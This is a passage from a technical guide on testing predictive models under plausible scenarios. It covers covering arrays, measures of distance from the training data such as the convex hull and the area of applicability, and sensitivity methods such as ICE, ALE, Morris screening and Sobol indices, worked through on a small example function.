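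A plausible scenario may or may not resemble the data. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, give two examples from political science. In 1990 many people worried that Poland might become an autocracy again, and the historical data contained autocracies that were otherwise similar to Poland. The data contained nothing comparable for the more far-fetched scenario in which Canada became an autocracy in 1996. A record heatwave, by contrast, is plausible but may be far from anything in a demand model's training set. Scenarios like that deserve the most attention, because users will probably meet them and the held-out test gives no information about them.

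The tester should write down the scenarios and the expected responses before running the model. Someone who sees the forecast fall by 3% in a heatwave can usually think of a reason (offices close early, people leave town), but could have explained a rise just as easily. An expectation such as "raising the afternoon temperature from 30°C to 38°C should raise the forecast by at least 5%" can turn out false, so a pass is some evidence that the model responds sensibly. A written list also makes it harder to try 200 scenarios and report only the five most striking. For each scenario, the list should give the input values, their origin, the harm from a wrong output, the expected response and the distance from the data. Testers can add scenarios as they work, as long as they mark them as later additions.

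### Keeping combinations manageable

Ten factors that can each be present or absent give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. Somebody has to write an expectation for each combination and judge the response, and although a computer can often run them all in seconds, a single run in a detailed simulator may take hours. Pairwise testing needs fewer tests, because it only requires that, for any two factors, each of the four pairs of values occurs in at least one test. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) lists the smallest number of tests that achieves this, which is six for ten factors. The survey's construction gives the following tests, where 1 means that a factor is present:

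| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With up to ten factors, six tests can cover all four combinations of present and absent for every pair. Every factor is absent in test 1 and present in exactly three of the other five tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so each factor can have a different set of three. Any two factors are both absent in test 1, and both present in at least one other test, because two sets of three tests out of five must overlap. The two sets are different but equal in size, so each includes a test that the other lacks,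 and each factor is therefore present at least once without the other.

The number of tests grows very slowly as factors are added. The software documented in *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) needs seven tests for eleven factors with two settings each, and eight tests for 20 such factors, out of more than a million combinations. Factors with more settings need more tests, but these make up an even smaller share of the possible combinations. According to Kuhn and colleagues, 180 tests can cover every pair of values for 20 controls with ten settings each, out of $10^{20}$ combinations.

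Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more factors. Any three factors have eight combinations of values, so six tests must leave out at least two of them. In the table, A, B and J are never present together. If A is a heatwave, B a public holiday and J a failure at a solar plant, a model that fails only when all three coincide will pass every test. The table also has no test with more than six factors present, and none with exactly one. The tester should add both kinds by hand, the first to cover the worst case and the second to help locate the cause of a failure. Covering every combination of three factors takes 12 tests, and every combination of four takes 24.

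Kuhn and colleagues cite studies in which pairwise tests could find between 50% and 97% of software faults. In a web server, about 40% of the failures came from a single value, another 30% from a pair, and almost 90% from three values or fewer. None of the four kinds of software they compared had a fault that needed more than six values to trigger it. In ten commercial projects they report on, two teams tested the same application. The teams with a pairwise tool found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as the teams that chose tests by hand, and 13% more defects in total. One of the paper's four authors runs a company that sells such a tool.

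These figures may not carry over to learned models. A fault in ordinary software often lies in code that runs only when a few conditions hold. A neural network mixes all its inputs into every output, so there is less reason to expect two or three factors to account for a failure. Reducing an input to yes or no also discards its size, and a model that works in a heatwave of 35°C may fail at 41°C. Pairwise coverage is an easy way to avoid obvious gaps in a list of scenarios, but passing these tests is weak evidence that no combination of factors will make a learned model fail.

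### Five checks of distance

The tester also needs to know how well the training data support each scenario. King and Zeng prove a simple result that explains why distance matters. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be two models that agree at a point $x^*$ in the middle of the data, and suppose that their slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$. Then at any other point $x$,

$$\lVert g_1(x)-g_2(x)\rVert\le (L_1+L_2)\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert .$$

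With slopes of at most 3 and 2, the two models can differ by up to 20 at a distance of 4. The actual difference may be much smaller, but this upper limit grows with distance.

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each input | Values beyond the recorded minimum or maximum | Unseen combinations, gaps within the range |
| Mahalanobis distance | Combinations that go against the correlations in the data | Gaps between clusters, curved relationships |
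| Convex hull | Combinations beyond the outer boundary of the data | Gaps inside the boundary |
| Area of applicability | Inputs far from every training example, including those in gaps | Thin support from one isolated example, changes to inputs with little weight in the model |
| Local density | Regions with few training examples | Whether the relation there is easy or hard to learn |

The range check takes one line of code and catches many data-entry errors, but it treats each input separately. Suppose the demand model receives temperatures from two neighbouring weather stations, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A reading of 2 or −2 is ordinary at either station, so the range check accepts both (2, 2), which is a hot day, and (2, −2). The second pair would mean that one station is very hot while its neighbour is very cold, which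 probably indicates a broken sensor.

**Mahalanobis distance.** This measure takes correlation into account. For a point $x$ and data with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

and for two standardised inputs with correlation $\rho$ this becomes

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\sqrt{\frac{x_1^2-2\rho x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}} .$$

With $\rho=0.9$, the denominator is 0.19. For (2, 2) the numerator is $4-7.2+4=0.8$, which gives a distance of 2.05. For (2, −2) it is $4+7.2+4=15.2$, which gives 8.9. Both points are at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the mean. The difference between the two stations' readings has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a difference of 4 is about nine standard deviations. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 12% of days lie further out than (2, 2), and practically none lie further out than (2, −2).

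Whether a distance is large depends on the number of inputs, because the average squared distance of the data equals the number of inputs. A distance of 10 is extreme with two inputs but typical with 100. The tester should therefore compare a scenario's distance with those of real examples rather than with a fixed cut-off.

Mahalanobis distance summarises the data as a single ellipse, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the city's largest factory draws 5 megawatts when it is closed and 50 when it is open, each on half of the days. The mean is 27.5 megawatts. If half the factory's production lines stop and the load falls to 27.5, the scenario's distance on this input is 0, although no day in the data has a load near that value. Every day in the data is at a distance of 1. The range check also accepts this scenario.

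**Convex hull.** The convex hull of the training data is the smallest convex region that contains all the examples. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A point $x$ lies in the hull of the examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if there are weights $\alpha_i$ such that

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i=1 .$$

Computing the boundary is infeasible with many inputs, since the number of faces can be on the order of $n^{k/2}$ for $k$ inputs. King and Zeng showed that a standard linear-programming routine can determine in seconds whether suitable weights exist, without computing the boundary. They applied this check to 5,814 yearly records of countries, asking in each case what would have happened if a full democracy had become an autocracy or the reverse. Only 28.4% of these scenarios lay inside the hull, although political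 researchers often ask questions of this kind.

The hull contains everything between the examples, so the half-closed factory also falls inside it. The hull is also sensitive to outliers. If a faulty record of (3, −3) gets into the temperature data, the broken-sensor scenario (2, −2) falls inside the hull, because it lies on the line between that record and the middle of the data. One such record among a thousand would barely change the Mahalanobis distance.

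King and Zeng recommend using the convex hull alongside a measure of how much data lies nearby. To calculate the distance between two cases, they take the difference on each input, divide it by that input's range and average the results. About a quarter of the historical records were within 0.15 of the scenario in which Poland became an autocracy, but only a few were that close to the Canadian scenario.

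Meyer and Pebesma designed the **area of applicability** check for environmental maps, which often cover the whole world but are based on samples from a few regions. One global map of soil worms, for instance, includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, where no training data was available. The tester first standardises each input and multiplies it by its importance in the model. For a new point $k$, the tester then divides the distance to the nearest training example, $d_k$, by the average distance between pairs of training examples, $\bar d$. The result is the dissimilarity index, $\mathrm{DI}_k=d_k/\bar d$.

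The threshold comes from cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts called folds, then repeatedly trains on all but one fold and measures the error on the one left out. For each training example, the tester computes the index using the nearest example in a different fold. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which Meyer and Pebesma define as values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. The cross-validation error averages over predictions made at these distances, which gives some reason to expect the same average error for new points no further away.

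Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated prediction tasks in Europe, where they knew the true values everywhere. On average, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside was considerably higher. In one task with 50 training locations and a target between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, and testers commonly use the spread of those predictions to measure uncertainty. In this task, the spread did not match the pattern of true errors, but the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true errors.

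The index is less useful for grading points inside the area. When Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate the error at each location inside the area, the estimates had an average $R^2$ of only 0.21 with the true errors. The simulated targets were clear functions of the inputs, so lack of coverage was the main cause of error. With a noisier target, distance from the data would presumably explain less of the error.

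The area also depends on how the tester forms the folds. In another simulation, the 500 training examples were clustered around 50 places. Random folds gave an error of 0.019 and a small area, because nearly every example had a close neighbour in another fold. Leaving out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area. It would be wrong to quote the lower error for the larger area.

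Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint lists other weaknesses. Taking the logarithm of an input hardly affects a random forest, which uses only the order of the values, but it can change the distances greatly. The weighting by importance has no formal justification. The threshold is partly a convention, since the preprint used the 95th percentile of the training values and the published version replaced it. The weighting also creates a risk for scenario testing, because an input that hardly varied in training will usually have a low importance, and the index may barely change when a scenario moves that input outside its training range. A range check on the unweighted inputs covers this case.

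**Local density.** One isolated training example can bring a scenario inside the area of applicability. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how many training examples lie within the threshold distance of the scenario. A count of 0 means the scenario is outside the area, a count of 1 means only one example supports it, and that example might be an error, and a count of 30 means the model had many similar examples to learn from.

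Schumacher and colleagues compared the count with the dissimilarity index in two simulations with 100 training locations each. Error estimates based on the index had an $R^2$ of 0.57 with the true errors when the locations were random and 0.40 when they were clustered. Estimates based on the count had 0.74 and 0.71. The count did clearly better, but two simulations with the same target are not much evidence. On real data about plant species in South America, the index was low in the western Amazon, which suggested good support, but the count showed that the predictions there were based on few similar examples. They caution that a low count need not mean a bad prediction. Where the target hardly changes with the inputs, one example may be enough.

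All five checks measure how well the data support a scenario, not the model's error there, so a model can be right about a scenario that they flag. The regression that matched Kepler's law, for example, did well on planets outside its training range. In 2008, Sambanis and Michaelides proposed measures that rely on assumptions about the process behind the data. King and Zeng replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), conceding that their own checks may be too conservative if such assumptions are correct, but arguing that researchers are usually not certain of them. The checks can also miss errors, as in a study of shipping where a model gave wrong answers to inputs that no check had flagged.

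Altering a scenario that starts inside the support of the training data can also move it outside, a risk that Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*. The tester should therefore run the checks on every altered version as well as on the original.

### Is almost every new input an extrapolation?

Many textbooks and papers define extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data. With many inputs, this definition can class most new examples as extrapolation, even when they come from the same source as the training data. The range check is enough to show this. Suppose a model has 1,000 training examples and a new example comes from the same source. On any one input, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values, so it is the smallest or the largest with probability 2/1,001.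 If the inputs are independent, the chance that at least one value is out of range is 18% with 100 inputs and 86% with 1,000. Any example with an out-of-range value is also outside the hull, and so are many examples whose values are all in range.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. It cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ others tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ is below it. This threshold is about 670,000 examples in 50 dimensions and about 11 trillion in 100 dimensions.

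Balestriero and colleagues argue that the relevant number is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, even if photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. A single curve can twist through a hundred dimensions, and its hull then has a hundred dimensions too. They also tested the internal representations of an image network, which have 512 dimensions. When they kept 10 of these dimensions, chosen at random, at least 90% of the test images were inside the hull on each of three standard datasets. With 30 dimensions, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%.

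Image classifiers perform well on these test sets, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not predict poor performance, and they call for better definitions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that in high dimensions, a model has to extrapolate in this sense even to handle new data from the same source as its training data. The check stops working entirely when there are more input variables than examples. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a new point then almost never lies in the hull, because all the examples fit in a flat slice of the space.

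Yousefzadeh and Cao reach a different conclusion from similar results. They found that 52% of the test examples lay outside the hull in census data, 54% in credit records, and 15% in the health records of US veterans with HIV. The credit and health records both have 23 inputs, and the health records include more than 800,000 training examples. Yousefzadeh and Cao propose that a model should log every extrapolation, along with its size and the inputs responsible, and that human experts should review the extreme cases. To get this information, they compare the new input with the closest point in the hull. For one veteran, a measure of kidney function was 5, which indicates severe kidney disease, but it was 88 at the closest point in the hull. A doctor would want to know that the model's prediction was based on data from much healthier patients.

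The veterans' data also support Yousefzadeh and Cao's claim that the number of dimensions is a poor guide. For 23 dimensions, the theorem's formula gives a threshold of only about 130 examples, though this is a rough guide because the formula describes a limit for large $d$. With thousands of times as many examples, 15% of the patients were still outside. Medical measurements have long tails, unlike points drawn from a ball.

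Their distances, however, appear to use the raw units of each measurement, so inputs with large numbers dominate. The same patient's creatinine level, another sign of kidney disease, was 10.9, compared with 1.1 at the closest point in the hull, but this difference contributes less than 1% of the squared distance. Most of the squared distance comes from blood counts and kidney function. In the credit records, some counts have the value −8, which is presumably a code for missing information because a count cannot be negative, but the calculation treats it as a quantity. A tester who adopts the method should first rescale the inputs and separate out such codes.

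The two positions can be reconciled. Balestriero and colleagues show that image inputs are nearly always outside the hull, so checking whether an input is outside does little to distinguish it from others. Yousefzadeh and Cao record how far outside an input is and in which direction, which can vary a lot even when all the inputs are outside. *Over-parameterization* (2022), for example, reports that all the test images in its earlier work were outside the hull, but by a "significant yet limited" amount. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses a related remedy, enlarging the hull to accept points slightly beyond it.

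The hull of the training data can differ from the support, which by definition contains any new example from the same source, however many inputs there are. With few inputs and many examples, the hull usually covers the support and any gaps inside it, so the check accepts too many scenarios. With hundreds of inputs, the hull covers only a small part of the support, so the check rejects almost every scenario. King and Zeng mention the definition by support but set it aside. Nobody can estimate the support reliably from a sample with more than a few inputs, so the practical checks are all substitutes for that definition.

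The term "extrapolation" is best reserved for inputs outside the support, where the training data provide no evidence about the correct output. A test report that relies on the convex hull should describe a scenario as "outside the convex hull" and give the share of held-out examples that also lie outside it. If that share is 52%, the held-out score already includes the model's errors on such inputs, and being outside the hull does not make a scenario unusual. But the score contains almost no evidence about inputs like a scenario that lies further out than 99.9% of the held-out examples.

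This comparison also works for images and text if the tester measures distance in a network's internal representation rather than in pixels or words. A two-dimensional plot of that representation is a poor substitute for measuring the distance. Each corner of a cube lies outside the convex hull of the others, but when Balestriero and colleagues plotted the corners of a high-dimensional cube using eight common methods, many appeared to be surrounded by the rest.

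## Varying the inputs and measuring the response

Once the tester has chosen a scenario and measured its distance from the data, the next step is to change its inputs and record how the output responds. The common methods differ in which inputs they change together, where they start and how they summarise the results. One small function shows most of the differences, because it is simple enough to work out every result by hand:

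$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1+x_2x_3 .$$

The three inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A given change in $x_1$ always has the same effect on the output, but the effect of changing $x_2$ depends on $x_3$, and vice versa. For example, raising $x_2$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output if $x_3$ is 1, subtracts 0.1 if $x_3$ is −1, and does nothing if $x_3$ is 0.

### One input at a time

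The simplest method starts from a base point, moves one input from a low value to a high one, and leaves the others alone. Dividing the change in output by the change in input gives

$$D_i=\frac{f(x_i=\text{high})-f(x_i=\text{low})}{\text{high}-\text{low}},$$

with all other inputs at their base values. For $k$ inputs this takes $2k$ runs of the model, plus one for the base point.

If the base point is the origin, $D_1=1$, while $D_2$ and $D_3$ are both 0, because changing only one factor leaves the product at zero. A tester would conclude that only $x_1$ matters. From (0, 1, 1), all three results are 1, and from (0, 1, −1), $D_2$ is −1. The results therefore depend on the base point as well as on which input is varied.

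Saltelli and Annoni give a geometric argument against the method in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Rescale the inputs so that the possible combinations fill a cube with sides of length 1, and start at the centre. Moving one input by up to ½ can reach the middle of a face but never a corner, so every test point lies inside the sphere that just touches the faces. With $k$ inputs, the sphere's share of the cube's volume is

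$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2+1)},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. Even 0.25% is generous, since the test points lie only on the ten lines through the centre and the rest of the sphere is empty too.

One-at-a-time tests leave most of a ten-dimensional cube unvisited, but so does any sample of practical size. Their more serious weakness is that they never combine changes. Cutting each of the ten ranges in half gives 1,024 combinations of halves. A random sample of 1,000 points will land in about 62% of these, whereas a one-at-a-time test from the centre never moves two inputs off their midpoints together. This does no harm if the inputs do not interact, because each input then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. But a tester seldom knows in advance that a learned model has no interactions.

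Changing one input at a time is still very common. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed highly cited papers from 19 fields and kept the 280 that contained a relevant analysis. They judged that 42% of these had not properly explored the space of inputs. One-at-a-time changes are sensible when the question is about a single case, such as whether a particular applicant would get a loan with a slightly higher income, because the question then specifies the base point.

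### Curves for single examples and for the average

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one real example would change if one of its inputs took other values. For example $i$ and input $j$, the curve is

$$c_i(v)=f\left(v,\,x_{-j}^{(i)}\right),$$

where $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ stands for the example's other inputs, which keep their recorded values. The tester draws one curve for each of $n$ examples. Partial dependence is the average of these curves, $\frac1n\sum_i c_i(v)$. With $K$ values along the horizontal axis, both take $nK$ runs for each input.

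In the worked example, the ICE curves for $x_1$ are parallel lines with a slope of 1. Each curve for $x_2$ is a straight line whose slope is that example's value of $x_3$, so some rise and others fall. Their average, the partial dependence curve, is flat, so it leads to the same wrong conclusion about $x_2$ as the one-at-a-time test from the origin, after many more runs. The differing slopes of the individual ICE curves show that there is an interaction.

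In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) modelled the depression scores of 156 clinical trial patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average curve for the treatment was flat, but switching treatment changed individual patients' predicted scores by anything from −3 to +3 points, a clinically significant range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones. Goldstein and colleagues recommend subtracting the starting value from each patient's curve, because curves that begin at very different heights are hard to compare.

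When the ICE curves cross, the tester can colour them by the value of another input to see whether that input is responsible. The tester can also compute partial dependence for two inputs at once, which recovers the surface $x_2x_3$ exactly in the worked example. This takes $nK^2$ runs for each pair.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which replace the long horizontal sweep of an ICE curve with short steps. The tester cuts the range of input $j$ into $K$ intervals with about the same number of examples in each. For every example, the tester runs the model twice, with input $j$ at the lower and at the upper end of the example's own interval, and records the difference. Averaging the differences within each interval and adding up the averages from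 left to right gives the curve:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{m(x)}\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i\in N_m}\left[f\left(z_m,x_{-j}^{(i)}\right)-f\left(z_{m-1},x_{-j}^{(i)}\right)\right]-c .$$

Here $N_m$ is the set of $n_m$ examples in the interval from $z_{m-1}$ to $z_m$, $m(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and the constant $c$ makes the curve average zero over the data.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) takes $2n$ model runs for each input, where $n$ is the number of data points, however fine the intervals are. With 50 values along each axis, partial dependence needs 25 times as many runs as ALE for one input and 625 times as many for a pair. For the 30,162 people in Apley's census example, partial dependence needs about 1.5 million runs for one input, compared with about 60,000 for ALE.

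When the inputs are independent, ALE and partial dependence both show a slope of 1 for $x_1$ and a flat line for $x_2$ in the worked example. The line for $x_2$ is flat because the change in the prediction at each step in $x_2$ is proportional to $x_3$, which averages zero. With either method, a tester who draws only single-input curves will miss the interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$. ALE has an advantage over partial dependence when the inputs depend on one another.

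### Screening with elementary effects

Max Morris's method of 1991 repeats the one-at-a-time test from many starting points. From a random start, the tester changes one input by a step $\Delta$, then another from the point just reached, and so on until every input has changed once. Each such path takes $k+1$ runs and gives one elementary effect for each input:

$$E_i=\frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_k)-f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

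After $r$ paths, the tester has $r$ effects for each input and calculates the average of their absolute values, $\mu^*_i$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma_i$. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out in the average.

In the worked example, the effect of $x_1$ is always exactly 1, so $\mu^*_1=1$ and $\sigma_1=0$. The effect of $x_2$ equals the current value of $x_3$. Its signed average is 0, but $\mu^*_2=0.5$ and $\sigma_2=0.58$. A large $\sigma$ shows that an input's effect varies across the input space, either because the input interacts with others or because its own effect is nonlinear. The method cannot distinguish these two causes.

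Ten paths take 40 runs for three inputs and 1,010 runs for 100 inputs. With ten paths, the standard error of $\mu^*_2$ is about 0.09. That is accurate enough to show that $x_2$ influences the output, but not to rank it against an input whose true $\mu^*$ is 0.55. Scholbeck and colleagues say the method is commonly used to screen inputs before calculating Sobol indices.

### Dividing up the variance

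Each input has two Sobol indices, a first-order index and a total index:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[\mathbb{E}(f\mid x_i)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},\qquad S_{Ti}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid x_{-i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

If the inputs are independent, $S_i$ is the share of the variance that fixing input $i$ at its true value would remove, on average. The total index is the share that would remain after fixing every input except $i$. It includes every interaction involving $i$.

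A uniform variable between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. The product of two independent ones has a variance of 1/9, so the variance of $f$ is 4/9. The share of this variance due to $x_1$ is 0.75, and the share due to the interaction is 0.25. The first-order indices of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0, because knowing only one of them does not change the average output. Their total indices are both 0.25. The three total indices add up to 1.25 because the interaction is counted for both $x_2$ and $x_3$.

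Testers should use the first-order index to decide which input to measure more accurately, and the total index to decide whether they can simplify a study by fixing an input at a convenient value. Fixing $x_2$ at zero based on its first-order index would remove the interaction, which accounts for a quarter of the variance.

For most models, the tester has to estimate the indices by sampling. The usual procedure draws two tables of random inputs, $A$ and $B$, with $N$ rows each. For each input $i$, it also makes a copy of $A$ in which column $i$ comes from $B$. Running the model on all of these takes $N(k+2)$ runs. Writing $A^{(i)}$ for the altered copy and $V$ for the estimated variance, two common estimators are

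$$\hat S_i=\frac{1}{NV}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(B)_j\left[f(A^{(i)})_j-f(A)_j\right],\qquad \hat S_{Ti}=\frac{1}{2NV}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[f(A)_j-f(A^{(i)})_j\right]^2 .$$

The second one is easy to check for $x_2$. A row of $A$ and its altered copy differ only in the second input, so their outputs differ by $(a_2-b_2)a_3$. The average square of this difference is $\frac23\times\frac13=\frac29$. Half of that is $\frac19$, and dividing by the output variance, $\frac49$, gives 0.25.

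$N$ is often in the hundreds or thousands. If a single run takes hours, engineers commonly fit a faster approximation, called an emulator, to a few hundred runs and use it to estimate the indices. The estimates then include the emulator's errors.

The table compares the methods for a model with 20 inputs, assuming 1,000 examples, 50 values along each axis, ten Morris paths and $N=1{,}000$.

| Method | Runs for all inputs | Number here | Result for $x_2$ in the worked example | Best suited to |
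|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | $2k+1$ | 41 | 0 from the origin | A question about one case |
| ICE and partial dependence | $nKk$ | 1,000,000 | Fan of lines, flat average | Seeing the shape of the response and its interactions |
| ALE | $2nk$ | 40,000 | Flat | Average shape when inputs are dependent |
| Morris | $r(k+1)$ | 210 | $\mu^*=0.5$, $\sigma=0.58$ | Slow models and long lists of inputs |
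| Sobol | $N(k+2)$ | 22,000 | 0 first-order, 0.25 total | Each input's share of the variation |

Most trained models can process a million rows quickly, so the number of runs is seldom a reason to prefer a cruder method. It matters much more when each run is a long simulation. Free software can draw most of the curves. For example, the R package in *Model-Agnostic Response Curves for Fitted Models* (Valavi, 2026) draws ICE, partial dependence and ALE curves for any fitted model.

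### The chosen range decides the ranking

Suppose the tester lets $x_2$ and $x_3$ vary between −3 and 3 and leaves $x_1$ as it was. The function has not changed, but the variance of the product rises from 1/9 to 9. The share of $x_1$ falls from 0.75 to about 0.04, and that of the interaction rises to 0.96. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ range from $-w$ to $w$, the share of $x_1$ is

$$S_1=\frac{3}{3+w^4},$$

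which reaches one half at $w\approx1.32$. Widening two ranges by a third is therefore enough to remove the lead of $x_1$. The Morris ranking reverses as well, since $\mu^*_2$ rises to 1.5 at $w=3$ while $\mu^*_1$ stays at 1.

Tunkiel, Sui and Wiktorski (2020), in *Data-driven sensitivity analysis of complex machine learning models*, give the example of a nozzle in which the flow is proportional to the square of the width. If the width can be anything from 1 to 50 mm, the flow can vary by a factor of 2,500 and the width is probably the most important input. If the width is always between 5 and 5.1 mm, it can change the flow by only 4%.

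A statement such as "income is the most important input" is incomplete without the ranges over which the inputs were varied. For a scenario test, these ranges should come from the scenario, and they may be much wider than those in the training data. Calculating the sensitivity indices over both sets of ranges is useful because a change in the ranking shows which inputs would become important under the new conditions.

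When the range extends past the training data, the indices also depend on how the model extrapolates. For example, a tree model might reproduce $f$ almost perfectly between −1 and 1 and, like most tree models, repeat its edge values further out. With $x_2$ and $x_3$ between −3 and 3, its shares would be about 0.36 for $x_1$ and 0.64 for the interaction, compared with 0.04 and 0.96 for the true function.

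### When the inputs depend on one another

The results so far assume independent inputs, which real data rarely have. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ are readings from two sensors that measure the same thing and are practically equal in every training example. Then $x_2x_3$, $x_2^2$ and $x_3^2$ are practically equal too. A model could learn any of the three, and a held-out test would not show which. But if one sensor reads 1 and the other −1, $x_2x_3$ is −1, while $x_2^2$ and $x_3^2$ are both 1.

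To draw the partial dependence curve for $x_2$, the tester sets $x_2$ to each value in turn while $x_3$ keeps its recorded values. Most of the resulting pairs could never occur while both sensors work. The curve is flat for a model that learned $x_2x_3$ or $x_3^2$, and a parabola for one that learned $x_2^2$. These three models make the same predictions on all the real data, so the difference between their curves comes from extrapolation.

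Permutation importance has the same weakness. The tester shuffles one column of the data, leaves the others in place and measures how much the model's error rises. *Annexe 3* of the guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, describes this as a way to gain significant insight into a model's logic. However, the readings from the two neighbouring weather stations have a correlation of 0.9, so on real days their standardised values differ by more than 1.34 only about 0.3% of the time. After one column is shuffled, they differ by that much in about a third of the rows. Much of the measured rise in error would then come from pairs of readings that almost never occur in real weather.

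*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) argues that shuffling correlated inputs makes importance scores misleading, and that a trustworthy score requires fitting at least one more model. In the experiments in the 2019 version, the outcome depended only on $x_1$, but a second input, $x_2$, was strongly correlated with $x_1$. Away from the data, the average prediction of 100 random forests also varied with $x_2$, because the trees' cells that extend into empty regions average training examples that are close in one input or the other. Shuffling therefore made $x_2$ look more important than it was. A hundred neural networks trained on such data agreed near the training examples but diverged away from them, which made their importance scores very noisy.

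Apley found equally bad results for partial dependence. The training data were 200 points scattered closely around the line $x_2=x_1$, and the outcome was $x_1+x_2^2$. For a tree with 100 leaves, the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was much too high at small values, because the average included outputs from the corner where $x_1$ is small and $x_2$ is large, which had no training data. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on each of 50 new datasets. The networks fitted about as well as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, while the ALE curves were close to the truth every time.

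Sobol indices become ambiguous too. If $x_3$ always equals $x_2$, the worked example reduces to $x_1+x_2^2$. Applying the definitions to this distribution gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ a first-order index of 0.21 each, since either one determines the square. Their total indices are 0, since neither can vary once the other is known. The first-order indices add up to 1.21, so they are no longer shares of the variance. The usual sampling procedure draws every column separately, which would hide the problem by giving $x_2$ and $x_3$ the same indices as for independent inputs, 0 for first-order and 0.25 for total.

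### Remedies and their costs

**Conditional sampling** replaces the shuffled value with a random draw from the input's distribution given the other inputs. If one weather station reads 2, the tester draws the neighbouring station's reading from a distribution with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The method needs only one more run of the tested model per example, but it also needs a good model of how each input depends on all the others. The tester can calculate that distribution exactly in simulations, but estimating it from real data may be as hard as the original learning problem.

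**ALE** needs no extra model, because each example moves only to the ends of its own interval. With the two sensors and a model that learned $x_2x_3$, a small step in $x_2$ changes the output in proportion to $x_3$, which is close to $x_2$. Adding up the steps gives $x_2^2/2$, up to a constant. The curve for $x_3$ is the same, so each input accounts for half of the parabola. Apley considers a similar case, the product of two standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$. The ALE curve is $\rho(x_1^2-1)/2$ (Apley's 2016 text gives twice this, but the factor of one half follows from the definition), whereas partial dependence is flat. Apley does not claim that either curve is right, and advises reading single-input curves alongside the interaction effects when there is a strong interaction.

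**Retraining without the input** avoids artificial rows. The tester deletes a column, trains a new model and compares its error with the original model's. This takes one training run for each input. A variant shuffles the column before retraining, which keeps the number of inputs the same. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* applied this variant to a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high when the original model ran on shuffled data, but low after retraining. A tester who used the first ranking to choose inputs might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

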